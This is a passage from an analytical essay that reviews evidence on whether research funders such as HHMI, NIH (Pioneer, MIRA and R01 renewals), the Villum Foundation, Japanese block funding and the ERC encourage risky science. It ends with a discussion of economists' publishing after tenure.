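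According to Nintil, Pioneers and HHMI investigators performed about equally well across the measures, followed by the finalists, the matched R01 holders and the random R01 grants. About half of the Pioneers' papers appeared in the top 1 per cent of journals, compared with 30 per cent for the matched R01 holders. The lower quartile of expert ratings for the Pioneers' work was similar to the upper quartile for matched R01 work. Experts rated HHMI papers slightly above the Pioneers' for both impact and innovation.

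The comparison looks different once costs are included. The Pioneers published fewer than 300 papers with their awards, and the same money spent on randomly chosen R01s would have produced about twice as many. Most of the random sets of R01s also had more citations in total. The Pioneers did better near the top of the citation ranking, which is where a programme for risky research should do better. The account gives no figure for highly cited papers per dollar, the number a funder would most want when choosing between a few large awards and many small ones.

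The evaluation does not show that the Pioneer Award caused its winners' success either. The winners already had slightly more citations than the finalists before the award, so the selection committee had apparently ranked them with some success. Some of the later gap may be that earlier difference growing over time. The sample of 35 winners is also too small to settle the question, because a few very highly cited papers can raise a group's average.

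In 2015, the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), the part of the NIH that concentrates on basic biology, began a much larger programme. Its Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA) gives each scientist a single grant for a broad programme of research, generally for five years. Applicants do not have to list specific aims and can change direction later (Lorsch, *Update on NIGMS Programs and Initiatives*, 2023). MIRA grants are also longer and on average larger than the institute's R01s. In return, scientists give up most other NIGMS funding. They also have to spend 51 per cent of their research effort on the grant (NIGMS, *MIRA*, 2022).

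MIRA bears on the question of scale. HHMI funds a tiny elite, but NIGMS wants to use MIRA to spread money more widely among talented researchers, according to its *Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA) (R35)*. NIGMS had 2,054 MIRAs and 2,182 R01s in the 2022 financial year. Seger's *NIGMS Director Highlights Uptake of MIRA Grant Mechanism, New Resources* (2024) reports that a year later MIRA supported 54 per cent of the scientists with grants of this type.

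MIRA holders also have more security than R01 holders, because their grants are much more likely to be renewed. NIGMS's *MIRA Renewals* (2022) compares the first round of MIRA renewals, in 2021, with R01 renewals. A summary from FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, gives success rates of 86 per cent for MIRA and 45.3 per cent for R01s. Among people renewing the first grant of their careers, the rates were 72 and 33 per cent. The figures do not show whether reviewers forgave failed projects or received stronger applications.

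There is little evidence on the research itself. In an initial analysis described in *NIGMS Director Highlights MIRA Program at Advisory Council* (Robinson-Hamm, 2022), NIGMS compared MIRA holders with matched R01 holders. Established scientists and the early groups of new investigators with MIRAs published significantly more papers a year than their R01 matches. More recent groups of new investigators showed no difference, perhaps because they had had less time to publish. MIRA holders also applied for fewer grants from other parts of the NIH, which may have left them more time for research.

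Robinson-Hamm doesn't give the sizes of these effects or mention any measure of risk or change of topic. It is also unclear how well the groups were matched. In a separate study of grant applications, NIGMS matched established scientists on race or ethnicity, sex, years since their first R01 and average NIGMS funding, but not on earlier publications. If it used the same match to compare output, any difference in output may simply reflect that more productive people were more likely to get MIRAs.

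No known independent evaluation separates MIRA's effect from the qualities of the people who hold it. The Good Science Project, which campaigns for better evidence on research funding, has proposed a small trial in which the NIH would randomly invite some scientists to apply for new grants of this kind and compare them with others it did not invite. The group also wants the NIH to give outside researchers enough data to compare these grants with R01s.

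## How NIH grant renewals treat risky work

HHMI could encourage risk more than the NIH does even if the NIH doesn't penalize it. To test whether the NIH does, Azoulay and Greenblatt looked at which R01 grants it renewed. On all four measures they tried, grants that had produced riskier-looking work were less likely to be renewed. The evidence for that gap is good, but it is much harder to show that reviewers dislike risk, or that they dislike it too much.

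### Four measures of risk

The study covers 103,164 grant cycles that began between 1980 and 2015. A cycle is one round of funding, which ends when the NIH renews the grant or the money runs out. Most of the 37,222 scientists were well established. On average, they had finished their last degree almost 19 years before the cycle began and had published 56 papers. The NIH renewed 45.2 per cent of the cycles.

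Azoulay and Greenblatt had no access to rejected applications, so they judged each grant's riskiness from the papers it produced. They measured extreme outcomes (the gap between a grant's best and worst papers), how disruptive the grant's most disruptive paper was, how far the research pivoted from the scientist's earlier work, and how much it stood out from the rest of the field.

They then adjusted for each scientist's age, sex, degree, citations and earlier NIH funding, and for their institution's NIH funding. They also adjusted for the year, the length of the cycle, and the institute and review panel that handled the grant, since some fields may be both riskier and harder to fund than others.

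The table compares renewal rates for the least and most risky grants with the rate for those in between. All figures are percentage points.

| Measure of risk | Least risky | Most risky | Gap | Gap after adjusting for papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | +5.1 | −4.4 | 9.5 | 4.3 |
| Disruptiveness | +8.9 | −2.2 | 11.1 | 4.6 |
| Pivoting | +4.1 | −2.8 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| Standing out | +2.7 | −1.3 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

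Azoulay and Greenblatt write the gaps with percentage signs, but their tables show percentage-point differences in the probability of renewal. The relative falls are larger. For extreme outcomes, the 9.5-point fall is about a fifth of the average renewal rate.

The 11.1-point figure for disruptiveness is not quite comparable with the rest. The other measures compare the top and bottom tenths of grants, whereas this one uses tenths of all biomedical papers. The average grant's most disruptive paper ranked above the 60th percentile, so the least disruptive group was probably small and unusual.

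The last column adjusts for how many papers the scientist published during the cycle and how good the journals were. Reviewers see those papers, and a risky project may lose its renewal because it produced fewer or weaker ones. If so, the adjustment hides part of the penalty for risky work.

The gap for extreme outcomes falls by more than half, perhaps because that measure partly captures quality. If all of a laboratory's papers rank in the top tenth by citations, its best and worst papers are at most 10 percentile points apart, and the laboratory counts as safe even if its experiments were risky. The gap for pivoting grows. Scientists who changed direction had a lower renewal rate than others with similar publication records, so a shortage of papers can't explain the difference.

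### Why novel work did better

More novel grants were more likely to be renewed, and this association was about as strong as the negative one between risk and renewal. Azoulay and Greenblatt measured novelty as the share of a grant's keyword pairs that had first appeared anywhere in the biomedical literature within the previous three years. Adjusting for novelty barely changed the association between risk and renewal.

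This makes sense if a project can be new without being likely to fail. A laboratory that applies a popular new technique to its usual problem will score highly for novelty, but may be fairly sure of getting results. The NIH asks reviewers to score innovation, and scientists build careers on originality, so even a cautious panel has reason to favour safe kinds of novelty. Novelty was almost uncorrelated with extreme outcomes and disruptiveness, and correlated only modestly (0.32) with pivoting.

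Risky work can also stop looking novel before many scientists take it up. Judah Folkman's early research on how tumours grow blood vessels met so much scepticism, and was so hard to build on, that few scientists pursued it for more than a decade. By then, a study that followed up his work might no longer have counted as novel.

However, the NIH does not favour novelty on every measure. *Encouraging Edge Science through NIH Funding Practices*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), classifies research by the age of the ideas behind it. From 2010 to 2016, the NIH funded work based on ideas 10 to 25 years old at a rate of 55 per cent, and work based on newer or older ideas at a rate of 45 per cent. A panel could easily prefer new combinations of well-established ideas.

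### Is the penalty too large?

Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that funders should be most willing to take risks on new scientists and novel areas, where they know least about a project's potential and so have the most to learn. But they found that riskier work went with a larger drop in renewal rates for new scientists than for experienced ones. A 10-point wider gap between best and worst papers went with a renewal rate 1.6 points lower among scientists on their first R01, and 1.2 points lower among those who had held one before. The penalty seemed smaller for members of the National Academy of Sciences, but there were too few of them to estimate it precisely.

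The evidence on novel areas is less consistent. The penalty for pivoting was more than 50% larger for grants of above-average novelty. Among the most novel grants, the penalties for pivoting and standing out were steeper than for other grants, but those for extreme outcomes and disruptiveness were not clearly different. In a revised abstract, Azoulay and Greenblatt accordingly claim only that the penalty "tends to be" sharper for more novel research.

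Reviewers may have an understandable reason to be harsher on newcomers, who lack the record that, for an established scientist, would suggest a failed project was bad luck rather than poor work. Gross and Bergstrom describe this problem, which can discourage worthwhile risks even when reviewers judge as well as they can.

The other argument that the penalty is excessive relies on patent citations. If reviewers hold risky grants to a higher standard, the risky grants that win renewal should be better than the safe ones. Azoulay and Greenblatt therefore counted how often patents cited papers from renewed grants. Their coefficients imply that the tenth of grants that pivoted most received about 36 per cent more patent citations than those in the middle, and that the tenth with the most extreme outcomes received about 46 per cent more. Adjusting for the number and quality of papers raises the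 first figure to 66 per cent but removes the second advantage.

A higher average is weak evidence of a higher standard, though. Suppose safe grants are worth 4, 5 or 6, risky ones are worth 1, 5 or 9, and reviewers renew anything worth at least 5. The safe grants they renew are worth 5.5 on average and the risky ones 7, although reviewers held both to the same standard. A better test would compare the grants that barely won renewal.

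The patents also appear to cite the same papers used to measure risk, not papers from the grant's next round. The result may therefore be weak evidence about whether the renewal itself was worthwhile. In a separate analysis of the next round, grants with more pivoting led to fewer papers but more citations. Azoulay and Greenblatt find that analysis less convincing because it largely uses earlier publication records to predict later ones.

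They also think some penalty for risky work may be justified. Scientists may be too optimistic about their own ideas, and a public agency has to show politicians steady results. Some failures teach other researchers something useful, but a funder has good reason to screen out those that don't.

The timing of renewals is another reason to expect a gap, because the NIH decides after the first results are in. In the invented example used earlier to explain Manso's model, the new method succeeds on the first attempt 40.4 per cent of the time and the known method 50 per cent. A funder that renewed every success and no failures would renew explorers at a rate 9.6 percentage points lower, even if it were indifferent to risk.

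Dropping a failed approach is part of sensible exploration, but losing the laboratory along with the project is harmful. HHMI's lenient first review and two years of notice made that loss less likely, whereas the NIH penalty already applied at a grant's first renewal. It is unclear how often the penalty closed a laboratory, because many of these scientists had other support. Only about 40 per cent of the papers they published during a cycle acknowledged the grant in question.

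### Applications the study could not see

Some of the scientists without a renewal never applied for one. This matters most for pivoting, since a scientist who has moved to a new subject may prefer to apply for a new grant. The study would count that as a failure to renew even if the new application succeeded.

Azoulay and Greenblatt think most scientists applied for renewal, because 34.5 per cent of renewal applications succeeded in 2015 and 35.9 per cent of the grants in their sample won renewal that year. The similarity is only mildly reassuring, since a scientist can apply again after a rejection. They add that a scientist deterred from applying by fear of rejection has suffered much the same penalty. That is fair, but it doesn't cover someone who moved on to other work.

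They also checked whether reviewers penalized scientists less for changing direction if the original proposal had announced the change, and reported a similar penalty either way. In the February 2025 version, however, the results for grants that proposed a larger change are identical to those for the full sample, including the number of grants. This looks like a copying error, and it leaves the claim without visible support.

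Other omissions probably make the penalty look too small. The sample excludes grants that produced no papers, which would include the most complete failures. It also excludes every proposal the NIH rejected at the start, when reviewers may have removed many of the riskiest. All four measures also depend on the assumption that a project's risk carries over from one round to the next.

A statistical check suggests that unmeasured differences between scientists would have to matter at least as much as the measured ones to explain the gaps away. Azoulay and Greenblatt still describe their results as associations rather than causal effects. The study was still a working paper in March 2026, when Azoulay's *Curriculum Vitæ* listed it with "Revisions requested". In a 2023 memo for Brookings, Azoulay urged the NIH to repeat the analysis with its confidential records of unfunded applications and to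 test changes to peer review in randomised trials.

### What scientists say they would do with more freedom

Grant records omit the projects that scientists never propose because they expect reviewers to dislike them. A survey of people funded by Fast Grants, a programme that paid quickly for Covid-19 research, gives some idea of how many such projects there might be. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite its finding that 78 per cent of respondents said they would change their research significantly if funders' demands did not constrain them. The changes included more ambitious programmes, new topics and hypotheses that others thought unlikely to succeed.

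The poll drew only 81 responses, all from scientists who had sought and won money from an unconventional funder and who may be unusually frustrated with ordinary grants. The programme's founders ran the survey themselves, and respondents risked nothing by saying they would be bolder. Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021) reports that 64 per cent also said the work would not have happened without the grant. That answer concerns a real project, but it may reflect the speed of the funding more than the freedom it gave. The survey is decent evidence that many of these scientists felt constrained, but poor evidence of what they would do with more freedom.

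### The Villum Experiment

Funders can also try to select risky projects. The NIH has special programmes for this, but they made up only 1.4 per cent of its R01-type awards in 2021. The Villum Foundation, a private Danish funder, built the selection process for its *Villum Experiment* around this aim, inviting ideas in the natural and technical sciences that will probably fail but could be very valuable if they work.

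Under the Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process* (2025), three panel members independently rate each application without knowing who wrote it. Each panel member also has one decisive vote, often called a golden ticket, and the foundation tries to fund every proposal that gets one. In September 2020 the Villum Foundation (2020) announced 51 grants from nearly 500 applications. Each was worth 1 to 2 million Danish kroner and ran for up to two years, so the programme funds a first attempt but not the long-term support that Manso's theory recommends.

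The decisive vote is meant to help proposals that divide a panel, which tend to lose when a funder averages the scores. Many scientists seem to share this concern. In an experiment, *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) asked biomedical researchers to choose between projects and found that they preferred those on which reviewers disagreed.

No known evaluation shows whether Villum's method produces more breakthroughs. Researchers at Aarhus University have studied the programme with funding from the foundation. Aarhus University's *Experiential affordances of research grant conditions* describes interviews with 24 recipients about whether the grant allowed them to take risks. The published study of the decisive vote also covers how recipients perceived risk, not what their research achieved, according to *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026).

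Wang tested the idea behind the vote on 10,625 papers that a computer science conference had rejected. One rule picked papers with a single unusually enthusiastic reviewer, and another those with the highest average scores. When each rule could add a tenth as many papers as the conference had accepted, the papers with the highest averages later ranked 7.75 percentile points higher by citations than those with one enthusiast, which did about as well as papers picked by lottery.

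This counts against the claim that a lone enthusiast usually spots something the panel has missed. But the papers described finished work, whereas Villum's reviewers judge untried ideas. Reviewers with only one vote may also cast it more carefully than they would give a high score. And average citation rank is a poor measure for a programme that expects most of its projects to fail, because a paper that transforms its field raises the average only slightly more than a merely good one does.

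## Block funding in Japan and European Research Council grants

Unlike reviewers for the Villum Foundation, reviewers in most competitions know whose proposal they are reading, so a scientist's rank and reputation can affect how much risk they will accept. A study of professors in Japan and another of applicants to the European Research Council (ERC) both suggest that the same kind of funding affects junior and senior researchers differently. The studies provide some evidence for this, but it is weaker than either abstract implies.

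### Two kinds of money in Japan

Block funding, unlike the grants described so far, reaches scientists without a competition, as when a government pays it directly to universities. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) starts from this distinction. Japan is a good place to compare block funding with competitive grants because its professors have long used both. *Funding model and creativity in science* (Wang, Lee and Walsh, 2018) reports that a chair at a national university, meaning a full professor and a couple of junior colleagues, got roughly $25,000 a year in block funding for research costs. The money did not depend on past results, and no panel had to approve the project. Professors could also apply for competitive grants, mostly from a government programme called Grants-in-Aid.

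Wang and colleagues began with 9,558 papers from 2001 to 2006 with an author in Japan, including extra papers from the top 1 per cent by citations. For 7,652 of these papers, they surveyed authors about the project behind the paper, and 27 per cent replied. The analysis covers the 1,399 papers whose respondents were assistant, associate or full professors, weighted to correct for the extra highly cited papers. Asking about the project was sensible because scientists often thank every current grant in a paper and leave out block funding.

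The study counts a project as competitive if at least a quarter of its money came from outside the researchers' own institutions. Three-quarters of the projects met that test. The definition is loose because it includes company donations and even some government grants awarded without competition. Two narrower definitions gave similar results, except that the difference between men and women was no longer statistically significant.

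Wang and colleagues measured novelty much as Tripodi and colleagues do, from the pairs of journals in a paper's reference list. For each pair they calculated

commonness = (times the pair occurred that year) / (times it would occur by chance).

They used the pair at the 10th percentile of commonness, so that a single unusual pair would not determine the score, and defined the paper's novelty as the negative natural logarithm of that pair's commonness. If chance would produce the pair 100 times and it occurred only 20 times, its commonness is 0.2 and the paper's novelty score is 1.61. The standard deviation of novelty scores across the sample was about 2.1.

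Competitively funded papers scored 0.35 higher on average, after adjustment for field, year, number of authors, number of references, foreign collaborators and the respondent's status. The difference is about a sixth of a standard deviation, and means that their 10th-percentile pair was roughly 30 per cent less common. Wang and colleagues had expected these papers to score lower.

They then compared researchers of high and low status, defined by rank, sex and university. The low-status groups were assistant professors, women, and anyone outside Japan's seven most prestigious national universities. The table gives scores calculated from their coefficients. In each comparison, the score for the high-status group's block-funded papers is set to zero.

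| Researchers | Block funding | Competitive money | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associate and full professors | 0 | 0.60 | +0.60 |
| Assistant professors | 0.71 | 0.37 | −0.34 |
| Men | 0 | 0.40 | +0.40 |
| Women | 0.28 | −0.27 | −0.55 |
| Seven leading universities | 0 | 0.89 | +0.89 |
| Other universities | 0.33 | 0.58 | +0.25 |

The advantage of competitive funding becomes a disadvantage for assistant professors and for women, but only shrinks for researchers outside the leading universities. Wang and colleagues write that there is no evidence of a benefit for this last group, but their coefficients imply a small, uncertain one.

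The reversals are uncertain too. The association between competitive funding and novelty differs between ranks by 0.94, with a standard error of 0.36, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The fall of 0.34 among assistant professors is less certain, because its standard error is about 0.30 by a rough calculation from the reported standard errors. The same calculation for women gives a fall of 0.55 with a standard error of about 0.45, and women led only 5 per cent of the papers. The study is decent evidence that competitive funding is associated with a larger gain in novelty for senior researchers than for junior ones, but weak evidence that it is associated with a loss for any group.

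Senior professors with block funding had secure status and could spend the money as they liked, yet their papers were the least novel of the four combinations of rank and funding in the table. This counts against the idea that freedom produces bold work. Fear of dismissal doesn't easily explain the assistant professors' results, because Japanese universities had traditionally given them secure jobs. They did have to compete for promotion, though, and reforms from around 2000 had begun to introduce something closer to an American tenure track. The full professor may also have controlled the block funding, which would have limited an assistant professor's freedom to use it. Wang and colleagues reply that junior researchers often proposed the ideas for individual papers.

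### Did the competition choose novel projects or create them?

Wang and colleagues tried to determine whether competitive grants select novel work or create it, using a survey question about whether the project had gone as planned. They reasoned that the grant could not have changed the course of a project that went as planned, so any difference in novelty among those projects must come from selection. About 63 per cent of projects had kept largely to plan. Competitive funding was associated with a novelty gain of 0.37 in those projects and 0.41 in the ones that changed course, and they infer that competition mostly selects novel work and does little to create it.

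Junior researchers again differed from senior ones. The association between competitive money and novelty was lower for assistant professors than for their seniors, by 0.79 among projects that kept to plan and by 2.06 among projects that changed course. Wang and colleagues suggest that winning a grant may push junior researchers towards safer work, perhaps because they worry about delivering what they promised or lack experience in managing the money.

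I doubt the test can separate the two effects. An assistant professor who waters down an idea to please reviewers, wins the grant and then follows the plan exactly would count as pure selection, even though the competition changed the research. Wang and colleagues concede that their assumptions are "perhaps heroic". They also had no data on rejected proposals, so they can't tell whether reviewers turned down bold ideas from junior researchers or junior researchers never submitted them.

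Researchers might also save their best ideas for grant applications and spend block funding on the rest. Or they might try wilder ideas with block funding and fail to publish, and those projects would be missing from a sample that begins with published papers. Wang and colleagues accept that such explanations could account for the higher average novelty of competitive projects, but they point out that the missing failures would have to follow opposite patterns among junior and senior researchers to explain the difference by rank.

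### Who wins European grants

The ERC study comes closer to separating the effect of funding from the effect of selection because it follows both winners and losers of the same competition. The European Union set up the ERC in 2007 to support "high risk/high gain" research. Its grants last up to five years and average about €2 million, and winners choose their own topics and teams. From 2007 to 2013, the ERC received about 43,000 applications and funded about 4,400.

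A panel of 13 to 17 scientists first judges a short proposal and the applicant's CV, and a little over a fifth of applicants get through. Outside experts then review the full proposals, and about half of the remaining applicants win a grant. The ERC reminds panels of its mission, but the panels decide how to apply it. One panel member warned applicants not to be fooled by the slogan and added, "do not forget the feasibility aspects".

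*Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2022) used 8,717 of 10,036 applications, leaving out those from people who had not published in the previous five years. Veugelers had sat on the ERC's scientific council. The ERC supplied the data but not the proposals or the reviewers' comments, so the researchers judged applicants' appetite for risk by their papers. They looked for papers that cited a pair of journals no earlier paper had cited together, and scored them higher when the two journals were further apart in subject. An applicant counted as having a risky record if at least one paper from the previous five years scored in the top 1 per cent for its field and year. About 14 per cent of applicants met this standard.

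In the raw figures, these applicants won about as often as everyone else. They were also more likely to have a hit paper, here one in the top 1 per cent by citations, and panels strongly favoured applicants with hits. After Veugelers and colleagues adjusted for hit papers, number of publications, country, field and other characteristics, these applicants were less likely to win than otherwise similar applicants. If a scientist with neither a highly novel paper nor a hit had a 10 per cent chance of a grant, the coefficients imply that the same scientist would have a chance of about 7 per cent with a highly novel paper alone, 20 per cent with a hit alone, and 15 per cent with both.

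The researchers report a larger penalty for early-career applicants, who were within 12 years of their doctorates, than for established scientists. The adjusted coefficients are −0.213 and −0.172, with standard errors of 0.056 and 0.071, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Where an applicant worked may matter more. The published version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (2025), reports a stronger penalty for applicants outside the top host institutions. A later review, *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025), adds that early-career applicants at top institutions face no penalty.

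The published title also replaces "risky" with "novel", which describes the evidence more accurately. An applicant with a highly novel paper may have sent the ERC a cautious proposal, and the study could not detect this.

Franzoni and Veugelers describe a study that did use proposals, submitted to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish funder. Individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. After the panels met, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to win funding than conventional ones with the same average score, compared with an average success rate of 21.4 per cent. This modest penalty seems to have come from the panel meetings.

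### What winners and losers did next

Veugelers and colleagues tested whether winning an ERC grant made researchers take more risks, using a difference-in-differences comparison with unsuccessful applicants as controls. They recorded whether each applicant published at least one highly novel paper in the five years before applying and, separately, in the five years after. They excluded 340 failed applications from people who won an ERC grant within the next five years, because that grant would have supported some of their later papers.

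The researchers compared grant winners with all unsuccessful applicants, and separately with those who had reached the second stage. The second group is the better control because its members had passed the same first stage as the winners. The table shows changes in the likelihood of publishing a highly novel paper, in the units of their statistical model (a probit) rather than percentage points.

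| Comparison | Change among winners | Change among losers | Estimated effect of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early career, all losers | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.23 |
| Early career, second-stage losers | +0.11 | −0.17 | +0.28 |
| Established, all losers | −0.04 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Established, second-stage losers | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Only the early-career estimates are statistically significant. The 2022 abstract reports a gain only relative to second-stage losers, but the results also show one relative to all losers. For a scientist who began with a 14 per cent chance of publishing a highly novel paper, the changes in the second row would raise that chance to about 17 per cent after winning and lower it to about 11 per cent after losing.

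About 60 per cent of the estimated gain therefore comes from unsuccessful applicants producing less novel work. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that young scientists who are turned down learn that funders don't reward risk, and choose safer topics before they apply again. About 37 per cent of unsuccessful applicants for the most junior grants reapplied. Winners have five years of money and a mark of approval that may help them get a permanent job, so they have less reason to avoid risk.

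Regression to the mean could produce much the same pattern. If panels tend to reject people who have just published a highly novel paper, the losers' records will tend to overstate their usual novelty and the winners' records to understate it. Early-career winners did start well below the second-stage losers and finish about level with them, not clearly ahead. But regression to the mean can't fully explain the pattern, because panels also penalized established scientists with novel records, and the gap between winners and losers in that group did not close.

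The gain also disappears when the researchers count papers in the top 5 per cent for novelty instead of the top 1 per cent, or use a measure like the one in the Japanese study. It is significant in the physical sciences and engineering but not in the life sciences. Winning a grant did not make anyone more likely to publish a hit. But the HHMI investigators pulled ahead only after four or five years, which is when the ERC study ends. The ERC study also recorded only whether a scientist had at least one hit, so it would miss an increase from two to four.

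### Why the two results are compatible

The Japanese and ERC findings can both hold because the studies made different comparisons. The Japanese study compared papers from competitive grants with papers from block funding, and the grant papers tended to be more novel. The ERC study compared people within one competition, which favoured those with less novel records. Suppose scientists use block funding for ideas with an average novelty of 4 and enter ideas averaging 6 in competitions, where the panels choose a set averaging 5.5. The panels would be biased against novelty, yet the papers they fund would still be more novel than those from block funding.

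There is some evidence that people sort themselves this way. Franzoni and Veugelers describe studies which found that scientists with novel records were more likely to apply to Swiss and French programmes for new or interdisciplinary research. Those applicants were less likely to win in Switzerland and no more likely to in France. The ERC's applicants fit this pattern less well, since their earlier papers were no more likely than the world average to be highly novel.

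The studies also measure novelty differently. The Japanese score rises with any unusual mix of journals, while the ERC study looked for extreme and unprecedented mixes. Panels may well like moderate novelty but distrust extreme novelty. When Veugelers and colleagues tried a measure like the Japanese one, the selection penalty for novelty was smaller but did not disappear.

Ke, Pan and Mao (2025), in *The geography of novel and atypical research*, interpret both studies as signs that grant selection struggles to recognise novel proposals, especially from scholars of modest standing. Both studies offer some support for the point about standing, but the average result in Japan conflicts with the broader claim about novel proposals.

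Neither study supports the simple claim that scientists do bolder work when they are free from competition. Japan's senior professors did not use the freedom of block funding for especially novel work. Established ERC winners' work did not become more novel with five years of generous money, perhaps because they already had secure posts and other sources of funds. If freedom from competition helps anyone, it is more likely to help junior researchers, who have more to lose from a failed project. Block funding can give them that freedom without a contest, whereas they must satisfy a panel to get it from the ERC. That is one reason a funder might want to reserve some uncontested money for them, though the evidence that they would use it more boldly is suggestive at best.

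A competition also affects the people who lose, and about nine in ten ERC applicants did. If rejection makes young scientists more cautious, the ERC could encourage its winners and still reduce novel research overall. Comparing winners with losers can't show whether this happened, because the estimate would be the same whether winners became bolder or losers became more timid. That requires comparing both groups with similar scientists who never applied.

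## Economists before and after tenure

Many of the established scientists who won ERC grants probably had permanent posts already, so comparing winners with losers reveals little about the effect of a permanent post. A more direct approach is to follow professors through the tenure decision, as Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep (2018) did in *Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?* for economists and finance professors who had worked at leading American universities. After tenure, their highly cited papers became rarer and their poorly cited ones more common. Brogaard and colleagues concluded that tenure does not lead economists to take bigger risks in the hope of a major success. But much the same pattern could appear if professors worked less hard after tenure, if their earlier luck ran out, or if they tried more ambitious projects that failed.

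### Following 980 professors

The researchers used CVs and archived websites to list everyone who had worked in a top 50 American economics or finance department between 1996 and 2014. They found 2,763 people, 2,092 of whom got tenure before 2014. To compare the same people over time, they kept the 980 whom they could follow for at least five years before tenure and ten years after.

That choice leaves out professors who left academia soon after tenure. Including them would have made the decline look steeper, so the choice is cautious. The sample also leaves out everyone who never got tenure, so the study cannot show how the tenure system as a whole affects risk-taking.

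Brogaard and colleagues counted papers in 51 leading economics and finance journals and split the credit equally between co-authors. They called a paper a "home run" if it was among the 10 per cent most cited of those published in the same year, based on citations up to 2014, and a "bomb" if it was in the bottom 10 per cent.

Even a bomb had to pass review at a leading journal, so it is hardly a complete failure. Projects that never led to a paper do not count, and neither do books or articles in psychology journals.

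### How large was the decline?

Both papers and home runs peaked around the year of tenure. The table shows how far they then fell.

| Professors | Papers, first two years | Papers, next eight years | Home runs, first two years | Home runs, next eight years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 980 | −30% | −15% | −30% | −35% |
| Tenured at public universities | −36% | −16% | −43% | −44% |
| Tenured at private universities | −30% | −12% | −25% | −32% |

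Together, the two falls left output about 40 per cent below its peak after ten years, and home runs about 55 per cent below. The chance that a paper was a home run fell from 20 to 15 per cent. Over the last eight of those years, the number of poorly cited papers rose by 35 per cent.

The 333 professors who began their careers at ten elite universities, such as Harvard and Chicago, had the same later declines as the full sample, 15 per cent in papers and 35 per cent in home runs. It also made little difference to define success more strictly, as a paper in the top 5 per cent by citations. The number of these papers fell by 29 per cent in the first two years and 32 per cent in the next eight.

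All these figures start from the peak, which makes the decline look dramatic. The next table compares average yearly output in each period with output in the tenure year, measured in papers per person with credit divided between co-authors.

| Period | No adjustment | Adjusted for calendar year | Adjusted for calendar year and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years before tenure | −0.155 | −0.168 | −0.092 |
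| Years 1 to 5 after tenure | −0.178 | −0.153 | −0.226 |
| Years 6 to 10 after tenure | −0.237 | −0.186 | −0.373 |

Without adjustment, professors published almost as much in the five years after tenure as in the five years before. After adjusting for the general rise in publishing over time, the years just after tenure look slightly better than the years before, and even years 6 to 10 look only slightly worse. Home runs follow the same pattern. Although this comparison somewhat favors tenured professors, because new professors start slowly and journals take years to publish their first papers, it gives a very different impression from a fall of more than half.

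The large decline in the last column is less certain than it looks, because the estimates there depend on the assumption that output is flat within each block of years. Years since tenure equal the calendar year minus the tenure year, so without that assumption, a regression with a separate baseline for each person and each calendar year cannot distinguish a steady decline after tenure from a steady trend across the whole profession.

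The choice of baseline may also explain a disagreement with earlier work. In a 2010 working paper, Li and Ou-Yang found no statistically significant change after tenure among 249 economics and finance professors. In a first draft of their study, *Why do we tenure?* (2016), Brogaard and colleagues attributed this partly to the small sample and partly to the method, which compared average output before and after tenure and so missed the rise and fall around the peak. Their point about the sample is reasonable, since most of Li and Ou-Yang's estimates were negative. But the averages might well matter more than the peak for judging whether tenured professors are less productive than untenured ones.

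### Would bolder research produce fewer hits?

Brogaard and colleagues present their study as a test of Manso's theory that protection from failure encourages people to try something new. In a June 2017 draft, they say that if professors take more risks, both their highly cited and their poorly cited papers should become more common. Only the poorly cited papers did, so the researchers reject the idea that tenure encourages risk.

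A critic who replied to the study in 2018 drew the opposite inference, that the fall in highly cited papers might be a sign that tenured economists are taking more risks. The critic argued that risky projects usually fail, so professors who take on more of them can expect to publish less.

This is a fair objection to the test, at least in the short run. In Manso's model, too, exploring lowers the chance of success at first. A professor who leaves a productive line of research for an unfamiliar one could easily have several poor years.

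But ten years is a long time to wait for risky work to succeed. The HHMI investigators pulled ahead of their comparison group after four to five years, whereas the economists' number of home runs was still falling long after that. With 980 professors in the sample, a few big successes should have raised the average even if most of the risky projects had failed. More risk-taking can explain the results only if the risks were mostly bad ones, the projects took more than a decade to succeed, or they succeeded in ways the study did not count.

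A count of home runs could miss a gain if professors gave up several moderately successful papers for one that transformed the field. The results for the top 5 per cent make this less likely. A footnote to the 2016 draft reports similar results for the top 1 per cent, but few papers reach that level, so those estimates are noisy.

The published conclusion, that economists take less risk after tenure, also has a problem. If taking more risk produces more home runs and more papers that hardly anyone cites, professors who switched to safe topics should write fewer of both. Instead, the papers that hardly anyone cites became more common.

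In their 2016 draft, Brogaard and colleagues argued that the decline pointed to less effort, and that any increase in risk-taking was too small to make up for it. By the 2017 draft they attributed the decline to less risk-taking, although the main regression results had not changed. They acknowledged there that this interpretation might be wrong. The later version also lists ways in which professors might be taking less risk, including presenting new papers at fewer conferences and seminars, which looks more like reduced effort than caution.

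A rough calculation suggests that the first explanation fits the numbers better. Two years after tenure, about 20 in every 100 papers were home runs. Suppose that another 10 were poorly cited, the same share as among economics papers in general. After eight more years of the reported changes, output would have fallen from 100 papers to 85, including 13 home runs and 13.5 poorly cited papers. If the quality of papers follows a bell curve, average quality would have fallen by nearly a quarter of a standard deviation, while the spread would have grown by only about 5 per cent. If 5 of the original 100 papers were poorly cited instead of 10, the spread would have grown even less.

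The published papers suggest that economists' work became somewhat worse on average after tenure, with little sign that they took bigger or smaller risks. But the calculation leaves out projects that never reached a leading journal, which would include most of the risky projects that failed.

### Evidence from acknowledgements

The critic also looked for direct evidence of effort in the number of colleagues thanked in a paper. Economists usually thank those who commented on a draft, so this number gives some idea of how much work went into improving the paper. The critic found that, if anything, academics increase this kind of effort over their careers, apparently to produce more home runs.

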